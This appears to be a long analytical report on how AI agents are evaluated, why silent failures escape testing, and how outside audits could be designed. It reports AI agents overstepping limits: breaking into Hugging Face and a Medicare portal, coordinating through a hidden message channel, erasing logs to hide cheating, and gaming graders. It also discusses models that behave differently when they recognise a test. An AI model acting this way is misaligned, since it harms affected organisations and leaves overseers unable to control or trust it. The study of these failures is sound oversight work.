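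Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, has engineers make spot checks, and releases changes to a small group first. Its evaluations missed the decline users were reporting. According to Anthropic, this was partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. A test that checks only the final result would record a success, even though a user watching the session would have seen the mistake.

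The routing bug was also too small at first for an ordinary benchmark to detect. It affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. Suppose a developer tests a model on 500 tasks, with one request per task, and the model normally passes 80% of them. The standard error of that score, which measures how far it is likely to be off by chance, is:

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) ≈ 0.018

This is 1.8 percentage points. Even if every misrouted request failed, the score would fall by less than one point, so nobody could distinguish the bug's effect from chance variation.

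Some users were affected much more than average. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, the same user's follow-up requests were likely to go there too, so a few people got repeated poor answers. On 29 August, Anthropic changed how it spread requests across its servers, which unintentionally made the problem worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong server.

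A fault in 16% of requests is large enough to show up in a benchmark, but only if test requests take the same route as users' requests. Anthropic has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, which suggests that its earlier tests did not cover them reliably. The result would also have depended on the platform tested, since misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud platform and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

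### Changes to the software around the model

A developer may test a model thoroughly and later change the harness. In March and April 2026, Anthropic made three changes to Claude Code that together looked to users like a broad decline in quality. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, dated 23 April, explains what happened.

| Date | Change | Effect | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
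| 4 March | Medium instead of high reasoning effort by default, to shorten waiting times | Users found the agent less intelligent | 7 April |
| 26 March | Removal of old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour | Because of a bug, the removal continued at every later turn, and the agent became forgetful and repetitive | 10 April |
| 16 April | An instruction to write less | Coding quality fell | 20 April |

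Anthropic's tests showed that lower reasoning effort led to slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waiting times on most tasks, and the company decided that this was a good trade-off. Users disagreed. Anthropic made the setting more prominent, but most people kept the new default, so data on which setting they chose could have made them seem content. Anthropic misjudged the trade-off, and more testing of the same kind would probably not have prevented that.

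The bug of 26 March, by contrast, got past human and automated code reviews, unit tests, tests of the whole system and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only after a session had been idle for over an hour, which is common when a programmer goes to lunch but unlikely in an automated test. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce. One suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested the public version. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Meanwhile, affected agents continued to edit files and call tools without access to the reasoning behind their earlier steps.

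The instruction of 16 April limited the agent's messages between tool calls to 25 words and its final responses to 100 words, unless the task required more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the agent's instructions to see what each one did, and used a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. A limit on the final response might also make an agent less likely to mention unfinished work, but Anthropic gives no figures on this.

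The changes did not affect the API, which other companies' software uses to access the models, so an outside evaluator who had tested Opus 4.6 through the API all spring would have found nothing wrong, however good the tests were. Anthropic's staff could similarly miss problems because some of them used a version of Claude Code meant for testing new features. The company now wants more staff to use the exact public version, and it has promised to run a broad set of evaluations on every change to the agent's instructions.

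A test harness can also make a model look more dangerous than the product that contains it. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI measured how often a model would compromise infrastructure during the same cybersecurity evaluation. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with ChatGPT's harness and instructions. The lower rate is encouraging for ChatGPT users, but it also means that results in one setting don't reliably predict results in the other.

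### Tests that a model recognises

A model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*, and behave differently as a result. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that this can distort results in either direction. The model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it infers that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

Some models remark in their written reasoning that they seem to be taking a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) recounts that when Schoen and colleagues (2025) inserted or removed such remarks, it changed how often the models took covert actions.

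More recent studies disagree about how much it matters when a model remarks that it is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites work by Aranguri and Bloom (2026), who found that models often behave more safely when they make such remarks. This is a correlation, and a model's caution might explain both the remarks and the safer behavior. Knecht and colleagues (2026) tested cause and effect by inserting or removing the remarks in open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters are public. This changed the models' answers only slightly, if at all.

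Both sets of results may be right, because the experiments used different models and looked at different behaviour. Removing a model's remark about a test also may not remove its recognition of the test. The model might have identified the test before writing anything, in which case it would behave much the same without the remark. To study this possibility, researchers use a model built to add type hints, which are notes about the kind of data a piece of code handles, when it recognises a test, even if it never mentions the test.

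A model that recognises a test does not necessarily exploit it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Nayan and colleagues (2026) found that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are three abilities that vary independently. A high recognition score is therefore weak evidence that a developer's results are wrong. Recognition is also imperfect. According to *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models could tell records of tests from records of real use better than chance, but that the best of them did worse than a simple human baseline. Newer models may do better.

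In the Hugging Face incident, some agents reasoned about a test and behaved worse as a result. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that these agents had read a public description of the evaluation and concluded that the grader would check how they obtained the answer as well as whether it was correct. Most had already obtained the correct answer by cheating, but in many cases they continued the intrusion to pass the check on their method. OpenAI's version of the grader did not include that check, so the extra effort did not improve their scores.

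Outside evaluators face the same difficulty. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions one that declined to assess whether a leading model was misaligned, because the model's outputs referred to being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable. A developer has one advantage because it can compare test runs with records of real use.

Most of this research concerns safety-related behaviour, such as covert actions or harmful answers. An agent that recognises a test might also check its work more carefully or admit failure more readily, but that would have to be measured separately. A developer could do this by running the same state checks on test tasks and real tasks, then comparing the share of completion claims that were false.

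### What developers publish

People outside a company usually have to judge its testing by what it publishes. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected information made public by the end of 2025 on 30 widely used agents. Twelve were chat applications such as ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code, five operated browsers or devices, and thirteen automated business tasks.

| What the researchers found | Agents |
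|---|---|
| No disclosed results from internal safety testing | 25 of 30 |
| No information on testing by third parties | 23 of 30 |
| Documented testing by third parties | 3 of 30 |
| A safety document about the agent itself, not only its model | 4 of 30 |
| Published results on capability benchmarks | 9 of 30 |

These figures describe what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. The researchers wrote "None found" where they found no public information and used "None" only for confirmed absence. They did not test the agents themselves and acknowledge that they may have missed internal evaluations. The companies had four weeks to correct the entries. Only 23% replied, four of them with substantive comments.

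When a deployer finds no test results for an agent, it can't tell from that whether the developer tested the agent and it did well, tested it and it did badly, or never tested it. Being told that the agent was tested may not help much either. HubSpot, a business software company, had an outside firm test the security of its Breeze agents but published neither the method nor the results.

Publishing results for the underlying model is not enough, as the changes to Claude Code illustrate. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Staufer criticises developers who focus on the language model and say little about the agent built on it. The same model may power many companies' agents. If one of those agents falsely claims success, the fault could lie with the model's developer, the company that built the harness or the business that configured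 the agent, and each may have tested only its own part.

The AI Agent Index does not show how well developers measure silent failure. Its safety fields include built-in restrictions, known security incidents and risk evaluations. An agent could have a complete entry even if its developer had never counted how often the agent falsely claimed to have finished a task. A developer that counted these claims carefully, but only for its own use, could have an almost empty entry.

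A developer can also decide how much outsiders examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the outside organisations METR and Redwood Research to investigate the break-in, but only the events of 7 to 13 July. The first warning signs had appeared inside OpenAI several weeks earlier.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

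Detecting the break-in, like detecting a silent failure, required somebody to read the records of what agents did and recognise what they meant, although the break-in was not strictly a silent failure. OpenAI's two accounts give the following dates, all in 2026.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a message for other agents in a shared internal service |
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using the messages and cases of forbidden internet access |
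| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to a cybersecurity evaluation, and on-call staff advise that the evaluation can continue |
| 5 July | Another alert follows an outage. Responders find that agents have gained administrator access to the service and take it offline |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
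| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a security incident |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether the incident affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate its own agents |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the break-in and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement publicly |

OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July, the day it found the connection, and told the public a day later. Most of the delay came in the eight weeks or so before that, after the internal team's observation in late May. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the response on 5 July did not know about the agents' message board or understand its significance. They therefore fixed the security weakness they had found and let the evaluations resume. On 17 July, OpenAI was still treating itself as a possible victim.

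The alerts worked, but the people who received them saw only parts of the problem. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI also later ran the automatic review system from its products on some of the agents' records and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. OpenAI already knew those records were bad, and it does not say how many false alarms the system would have raised in ordinary work. Still, the test suggests that the company already had a tool that could have helped.

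The records may need protection from the agent. OpenAI reports that some models tried to erase or alter their outputs or message logs, reasoning explicitly that this would keep the evaluator from realising they had cheated. Someone who checks a tool log therefore needs to know that the agent could not have changed it.

### The Medicare access

The review that followed the Hugging Face incident uncovered an earlier one. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November. The dates are in Australian time.

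| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gains access to the portal (18 June in the United States) |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident internally |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email almost 36 hours later |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline |
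| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the incident |
| 24 September | The Australian government makes it public |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the incident in its records and at least another 29 to tell the agency. The government was also slow, since the prime minister's office heard nothing for nine days after the email arrived. Services Australia initially rated the incident as low impact.

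Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had delayed contacting those affected because it wanted to understand more of the facts, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He conceded that OpenAI should have told them much sooner, even with incomplete information. Checking first has some merit, since a premature warning can send an agency looking for a problem that does not exist. But Services Australia took its portal offline within days of reading the email, and with an earlier warning it could have done so while OpenAI continued to investigate.

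OpenAI is spending more than US$500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents using AI models, which suggests how much material had gone unread. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) adds that the search covers agent testing back to November 2025. By the time of the hearing, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of cybersecurity incidents involving its agents. No team of people could read 50 petabytes of records, but an AI reviewer can miss failures too, as the results for AI graders show.

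### What only insiders could find

The developer was still indispensable in all these cases. Users of Claude noticed the decline in 2025, but none of them could have found the compiler fault from outside. It came and went depending on unrelated operations and whether debugging tools were running, and the same request could succeed once and fail the next time. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the fault until August 2025, when engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. Tracing the fault required access to the code, its history and the specialised hardware.

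The 2026 decline in Claude Code was similar. Three changes with different start dates affected different groups of users, so the complaints looked inconsistent. Someone with Anthropic's release history could compare the dates with the complaints and test each change separately. A user could show that the agent had become forgetful, but could not have known that the cause was a piece of code meant to run once.

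Anthropic's engineers depended on users for the first clue, and the company credits those who described specific changes or posted examples that engineers could reproduce. Anthropic also limits when its engineers may read conversations that users have not reported, so a developer may have a record of a failure that it is not free to read. These limits protect privacy but slowed the 2025 investigation.

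In the Medicare case, the first clue came from OpenAI's own records. The Australian systems had not detected the access, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted investigators to find out why. Kwon agreed at the inquiry that the breach might never have been discovered if OpenAI had not sent its email. An outside evaluator without access to OpenAI's records would probably have missed it too.

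### What more in-house effort could fix

A developer can do much to fix unrepresentative tests and catch problems from harness changes without outside help. It can run evaluations on the systems that serve its users, test the exact public version of an agent, leave sessions idle and resume them, and introduce changes gradually. Some of this needs better tools more than it needs more staff. When Anthropic gave Opus 4.7 the faulty change to Claude Code and all the relevant code, the model found the bug that human reviewers had missed, though Opus 4.6 did not find it. Tests will still leave out some of what users do, so a developer also needs a quick way to connect complaints with recent changes.

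Reading records in time also depends largely on effort. OpenAI could have applied its automatic review to internal evaluations before July and made sure that the team responding to an outage knew what another team had seen in May. It has since announced more monitoring and a central process for responding to incidents.

Test recognition is harder to fix. Running more tests of the same kind measures more precisely how a model behaves in tests, which may not be how it behaves in use. More realistic tests and comparisons with real use should help. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activations so that it behaved in the test as it did with real users. This requires access to the model's internals, which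 a developer has and an outside evaluator usually lacks, so an evaluator's independence would not solve the problem by itself.

More in-house testing cannot solve the problem of disclosure. A developer that doubles its testing may learn a great deal about its agent, but a deployer learns nothing from results the developer keeps private and cannot tell whether the published ones are typical. The same applies to incidents. OpenAI had recorded the Medicare access by 12 August, and more testing would not have led to the 10 September email being sent sooner. Kwon told the inquiry that the company now notifies affected parties immediately. To verify that, someone outside OpenAI would have to see when its staff first recorded each incident.

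## The argument for outside evaluators and the conditions it depends on

There are four arguments for outside evaluators, and each depends on premises that may not hold. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes a version of all four. It proposes that independent experts with access to confidential information should regularly audit the companies that build the most capable AI systems.

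| Argument | Premises |
|---|---|
| Outsiders make different mistakes | Their methods differ from the developer's and can detect some of the faults it missed |
| Outsiders gain less from a good result | Their income and future work do not depend on what they find |
| Outsiders can compare developers | Several developers take the same test under similar conditions |
| Buyers and the public can believe outsiders | Readers can see who paid, what the evaluators examined and what they found |

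An evaluator may meet the conditions for one argument but not for another. For example, a university laboratory that subscribes to five public agents can compare them fairly, but it cannot see which failures their developers already knew about.

### Different mistakes

Suppose an agent has 100 faults. The developer's tests miss 30 of them, and outside evaluators, who know the agent less well, miss 40. The number that gets past both depends on how many of the developer's 30 the outsiders also miss:

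share both miss = share the developer misses × share of those that the outsiders also miss

If the outside evaluators' errors are independent of the developer's, the evaluators miss 40% of the 30 faults, and 12 remain. If they reuse the developer's tests, all 30 remain because those tests overlook them.

| What the outsiders do | Share of the developer's misses they also miss | Faults both miss |
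|---|---|---|
| Concentrate on what the developer left untested | 20% | 6 |
| Err independently of the developer | 40% | 12 |
| Share many of the developer's tests | 70% | 21 |
| Use only the developer's tests | 100% | 30 |

The outsiders miss 40 of the 100 faults in every row, so the difference in how many faults remain undetected comes entirely from which ones they miss. Outsiders who missed 60 faults would leave only 18 undetected if their errors were independent of the developer's, while outsiders as good as the developer would leave 30 if they repeated its tests.

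Two teams' errors are seldom fully independent, because some faults are hard for everyone to find. An outsider can also mistake half a sales table for a complete one, for example. Both teams may also rely on the same kind of AI grader, such as the one that passed 92% of the failed runs in Im's study, or on the same public benchmark with faulty answer keys. Outsiders therefore add most when they write their own tasks and state checks. Brundage and colleagues similarly want auditors to define their own measures instead of confirming the ones a company has chosen.

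Evaluators can still benefit from seeing the developer's tests. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that internal results and methods help outsiders find a developer's blind spots. Without that information, evaluators would have to guess which areas the developer had left untested.

There is some evidence that outsiders find faults developers have missed. Brundage and colleagues cite government testers in the UK and the US who found safety problems in unreleased models, which the developers then fixed. These cases do not show how many faults both sides missed, or that the second team has to come from outside. A developer could get the same reduction from 30 faults to 12 with a separate in-house team that uses its own methods, although that team would still work for a company that wants a good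 result.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Developers decide whether their own products are ready while competing to release them quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that this pressures safety teams to narrow their tests or approve a release too soon. Outside evaluators escape that pressure only if the developer has little power to reward or punish them. A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat measured how pollution audits differ when the audited company has that power and when it doesn't.

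Since 1996, Gujarat has required industrial plants that could pollute heavily to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant chose and paid the private firm that audited it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the state's regulator, that randomly assigned about half of 473 plants in two industrial regions to a reformed system.

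| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees (US$480) | A central pool, 45,000 rupees on average (US$900) |
| Checks on the auditor | Little oversight in practice | Independent engineers repeated 20% of the readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit |
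| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

Auditors usually charged less than the estimated cost of taking and analysing the samples, so some had probably not taken all the readings they reported. For one air pollutant, they reported that 93% of plants were within the limit, but independent engineers measured the same plants and found 59% above it. The auditors' figures also clustered just below the limit, where they would show compliance without looking suspiciously good.

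Some audit firms worked under the old and reformed systems at once, and they reported fewer plants as compliant when the plants had not chosen or paid them. The reform therefore improved auditing at least partly by changing how the same firms behaved, not simply by replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

Plants under the reformed system also polluted less. Average emissions fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the worst polluters cut back. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only about three percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to how the regulator used its powers. It rarely imposed its harshest penalties for small violations, but it threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit.

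The plants received the reforms as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that they helped, but this comparison over time was not randomised. The reform did not end false reporting, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the engineers who repeat the readings might eventually collude with the auditors.

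### What carries over to AI

The unreliable auditors in Gujarat were all outsiders, and they worked under rules that looked strict. The regulator had to recertify them every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm could lose its certificate for a false report. A claim that a third party tested an AI agent is therefore weak evidence unless the reader also knows who chose and paid that party.

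Brundage and colleagues similarly cite the accounting failures at Enron and Wirecard as a warning about auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Only a few companies build the most capable AI systems, so an evaluator who depended on their fees would be in the same position from the start.

Other parts of the experiment do not transfer so easily:

- Gujarat had numerical limits and standard ways of measuring pollution. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, find no stable scientific consensus on managing the risks of the most capable AI systems. Counting silent failures is closer to measuring pollution than most AI evaluation is, because a refund is either in the database or missing. Even so, someone has to decide how to count ambiguous reports.
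- The engineers typically repeated a reading about ten days later, at the same chimney or outlet. An AI developer may have changed the agent by then, so a second team would need the original version or complete records of the runs.
- Gujarat had 42 audit firms to choose from in the first year. Random assignment means much less if only two or three evaluators can do the work.
- The regulator could close a plant. A developer that faces no penalty could respond to an honest report by ignoring it or by not inviting the evaluator back.

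Brundage and colleagues propose a fairly close counterpart to the repeated readings, an "auditor of auditors" with the power to revoke an evaluator's accreditation, modelled on the body that oversees company auditors in the US. They also recommend that evaluators disclose their financial ties, that standard contracts prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and that staff wait before moving between evaluators and developers. Developers would still pay for the audits under these measures, and the researchers call for urgent work on other ways to fund them. In Gujarat, the central pool held money raised for the study, so the experiment does not show who would pay for such a system permanently. For AI, developers could pay a levy into a fund from which an independent body hires the evaluators.

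### One test for several developers

One evaluator can give every developer's agent the same tasks and score the results with the same measure and counting rules. Of the arguments for outside evaluation, this one depends least on developers' cooperation, because an evaluator can buy access to public agents as any customer would. To keep the comparison fair, the evaluator has to write new tasks regularly and keep some secret, or developers may train their agents for the test.

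Comparing internal practices, such as how quickly companies respond to alarms, requires the developers' consent because public access is not enough. Brundage and colleagues point out that if only the more careful companies agree, those companies bear the burden of the audits while the public remains exposed to the least careful ones. If most developers take part, evaluators can also pass effective safeguards from one company to another.

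One objection is that evaluators could also pass on trade secrets. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues acknowledge that someone who works with several developers might do so unintentionally. A developer can limit the risk by giving evaluators only the information they need, through temporary accounts. Comparing silent failure rates requires very little confidential information.

### Whether buyers can rely on the result

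Careful and careless developers can make the same safety claims, but careful developers spend more to back them up. Brundage and colleagues argue that credible audits would let buyers tell the two apart and reward the careful ones. Deployers would also avoid the expense of investigating every agent themselves.

The public seems to want outside checks. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites a poll in which 86% of Americans favoured mandatory independent safety standards for AI developers, even if development slowed. In another, 67% had a positive impression of independent verification organisations, bodies licensed to check AI systems against set criteria. The second poll comes from Fathom, an organisation that helped to define the idea. Support for such bodies in principle also does not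 show that people would understand their findings.

A certificate can also create false confidence. Financial auditors have long struggled with what Brundage and colleagues call an "expectations gap", because the public tends to believe that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, while the auditors promise much less. Something similar could easily happen with AI agents. Suppose an evaluator runs an agent 300 times and finds no silent failures. The highest true failure rate *p* that is still reasonably compatible with this result satisfies:

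(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

This gives a rate of about 1%, so a company that runs the agent 50,000 times a month could still have up to 500 silent failures in that time, even if its tasks were exactly like those in the test. If they were harder, it could have more.

Kalkar and colleagues would limit each finding to a particular version of a system and to stated uses and conditions, and list what the evaluator did not examine. They oppose certifying a developer or brand as a whole. For silent failures, a useful certificate would also give the full counts behind the chosen measure.

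### How much an evaluator can see

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues distinguish three kinds of access to a model. With black-box access, evaluators can only send requests and read the replies. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, and white-box access adds a full one. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) examines a broader arrangement in which evaluators can use a developer's systems, talk to its staff and read its documents much as an employee would. The last column below applies each kind of access to silent failures.

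| Access | What evaluators can use | What they could learn about silent failures |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Requests and replies, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | How often the agent falsely claims success on their own tasks |
| Grey-box | Also some internals, such as activations or the probabilities of possible next words | Whether the model shows internal signs of recognising a test |
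| White-box | All internals, and the ability to retrain the model | Whether the agent reports failure less honestly when it does not recognise the test |
| Embedded | Internal systems, staff and documents | Whether test results match records of real use, and what the developer knew |

Black-box access is enough to count silent failures, provided evaluators can inspect the environment after each run and test the product customers use, not just the model. Deeper access is more useful for explaining failures and checking whether test results are representative.

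Evaluators also need time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues report that some get more than 20 working days before a model's release, while others get less than a week or no early access at all. With only a few days, an evaluator may have to run tests it already has, which makes its errors more like everyone else's. A longer evaluation takes more of the developer's staff time and can delay a release. Standard contracts and a single contact person at the company would reduce these burdens but not remove them.

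Deeper access increases the risk of leaks. For example, the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words can reveal details of its size and design, and on-site evaluators may come across secrets unrelated to their work. Charnock, Williams and colleagues argue that on-site work still allows stronger security than remote access to the same material, because the company can supervise evaluators and restrict what they take away. Nuclear power, banking and drug manufacturing all have on-site inspections, so secrecy alone is a weak reason to refuse on-site evaluation, though it can justify withholding a particular document.

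### How much a reader can conclude

How far readers can trust an audit depends on more than the evaluator's access. An evaluator might receive thousands of documents and still have to take the company's word that they are complete. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

| Level | What it involves | Status in January 2026 |
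|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mainly assess a particular system | The best current practice, and the recommended minimum |
| AAL-2 | Auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and look at risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Auditors take still less for granted | Not yet feasible |
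| AAL-4 | Auditors can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Even the recommended goal for the most advanced developers leaves some room for a company to mislead its auditors. Publishing the level could help narrow the expectations gap, though a buyer who doesn't know the scale might think "AAL-1" is a top grade.

A high level would also be little evidence about silent failures if the auditors never examined them. The proposed audits cover unreliable behaviour, but mainly where it could cause serious harm. Brundage and colleagues compared their categories with 300 recorded AI incidents and left out, for example, a machine learning book with invented citations because the harm was too small. The audits also exclude companies that only deploy other companies' models. Many ordinary silent failures would therefore fall outside these audits.

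### Seven questions for an embedded assessment

Charnock, Williams and colleagues divide the design of an embedded assessment into seven questions.

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring of the developer's internal agents, limits on those agents, model alignment | At least these three |
| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff, documents | All three, with the same access as employees who do similar work |
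| How long do they stay? | Fixed period, flexible period, continuously | Continuously |
| When do they assess? | When the developer chooses, periodically, after certain events, unannounced | Continuously, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms apply? | Access, security, independence, legal protection | Agree on all of them in advance |
| What do they publish? | Nothing, a statement that the assessment took place, a summary, a detailed report | A detailed report at least every three months |
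| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, an oversight body, a government body | A senior employee, then the board or a similar body, and eventually a government body for the worst unresolved cases |

These recommendations address risks from a developer's own use of AI, such as agents that escape their restrictions. An evaluator could follow all of them without counting how often a customer's agent falsely reports success. Since evaluators would already have access to records and staff, the developer could extend the assessment to cover such reports. For example, evaluators could check a random sample of completion claims from internal work against the results.

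Continuous assessment would require many more skilled evaluators than occasional testing does. Brundage and colleagues suggest that evaluators form consortia and that the field set up a tiered accreditation scheme. Expanding quickly could produce evaluators who merely work through a checklist. Some of the work does not need rare expertise. A competent programmer who knows the airline's rules can write a state check for a refund, though examining a model's activations takes a specialist.

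### Who controls the evaluation

An evaluator with good access may still lack control over its own work. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) says that independent evaluators must be able to choose their methods, interpret the results and publish them without undue influence. They must also be able to run tests, repeat them and continue testing over time.

In 2025, government institutes from several countries jointly tested AI agents, with Singapore and the UK leading the testing. Kenyan researchers wrote tasks about fraud and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili, but Adan and colleagues found no record that the Kenyan researchers ran any of the models. Adan and colleagues also found that, in twelve African evaluation projects, evaluators who controlled a test's design were never more than partly independent when others controlled the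 computers, funding or access to models. This result follows partly from their definition of independence, which requires lasting access to such resources. Still, it identifies a weakness that Gujarat's central pool would not have fixed, because a developer that does not pay an evaluator can still deny it access.

This is the main reason to worry that developers could capture the evaluators they host. Kalkar and colleagues fear that embedded assessments will make it normal to evaluate AI on the developers' terms. Charnock, Williams and colleagues answer that contracts can fix the terms in advance and that a developer should have to give the evaluator a specific reason for withholding information. These measures would make it harder for a developer to obstruct an evaluation in progress, but they would not oblige it to renew the contract.

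Both sides have a point, because the only people who can see a developer's records are there with its permission. One way to reduce the risk is to use two evaluators, one embedded with the developer and one who tests the public product, which requires no invitation. If the embedded evaluator reported few false claims and the other found many, readers would have reason to ask why. The second evaluator's role would be similar to that of the engineers in Gujarat who repeated the auditors' readings.

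Control over publication matters for the same reason. If a developer can block unfavourable reports, readers can learn little about its agents from the favourable ones, even if they are entirely true. Charnock, Williams and colleagues propose letting the developer read a report before publication and remove sensitive information under narrow rules. The evaluator would keep editorial control and state whether the removals affect the conclusions. The developer would then publish which recommendations it plans to adopt.

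Evaluators who work without an invitation also need legal protection. Adan and colleagues note that researchers who probe AI models risk losing their accounts or facing legal threats. A "safe harbour" would protect those who test in good faith. Brundage and colleagues support this if evaluators follow established good practice, so that the protection does not excuse careless or harmful testing. Developers may also have legal worries, because an embedded evaluator could uncover misconduct. Contracts can set out what happens if a court demands the evaluator's documents, but they should not let the developer hide the misconduct.

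### Testing again after an update

An evaluation's findings can go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues want each evaluation to list the assumptions it depends on and to expire automatically when one of them no longer holds. Testing on a fixed schedule is not enough. An evaluator who tested Claude Code on 1 March and again on 1 June 2026 would have missed the entire decline in its quality that spring.

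Repeating a full evaluation after every small change would be expensive. Brundage and colleagues suggest automated monitoring for things that change often, a review after major releases or serious incidents, and periodic in-depth assessments of slower-moving matters such as how a company makes safety decisions. For silent failures, an evaluator could rerun a small set of state checks after each update and start a larger investigation if the results worsened. A small set would catch only large changes in the situations it covers.

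### When in-house testing is enough

All this would be excessive for many uses of AI. Kalkar and colleagues accept that a developer's own testing, or compliance with existing rules for an industry, is sometimes sufficient. They argue that the need for outside evaluation depends more on the use than on the model, because the same model may not need it for drafting emails but does for screening job applicants. They want lawmakers to set the criteria for deciding, including how severe and reversible the harm could be, how many people it could affect and whether those people could contest a decision.

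The objection is therefore right about low-risk uses, but silent failures can make a use look less risky than it is. A missing refund of $686 is easy to correct once the customer notices it. Until then, she has no reason to complain, and the airline may wrongly take the lack of complaints as a sign that its agent works well. Before deciding that in-house testing is enough, the airline could check a random sample of completed refunds against its database, which requires no outside evaluator or access to the developer's secrets.

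## What outside evaluators have found and missed

By September 2026, METR had carried out two embedded assessments at leading AI developers, the first of their kind according to Charnock, Williams and colleagues. In March, it spent three weeks testing how Anthropic monitors its internal agents and found several weaknesses the company had not known about. In July and August, it worked with Redwood Research inside OpenAI to investigate the break-in at Hugging Face.

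### Six days at OpenAI

Two METR employees and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They wanted to know what the agents had done and why. The agents had been taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and bring back a hidden code as proof.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) traces the attack on Hugging Face partly to the test the agents were taking. The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into in the required way. Agents with an impossible task began looking for ways to cheat, and some found a channel where they could leave messages for other agents, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. Roughly 1,200 agents used the channel, and about 700 of them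 (58%) joined the attack. Of the 533 that were active on it before the attack began, more than 90% took part.

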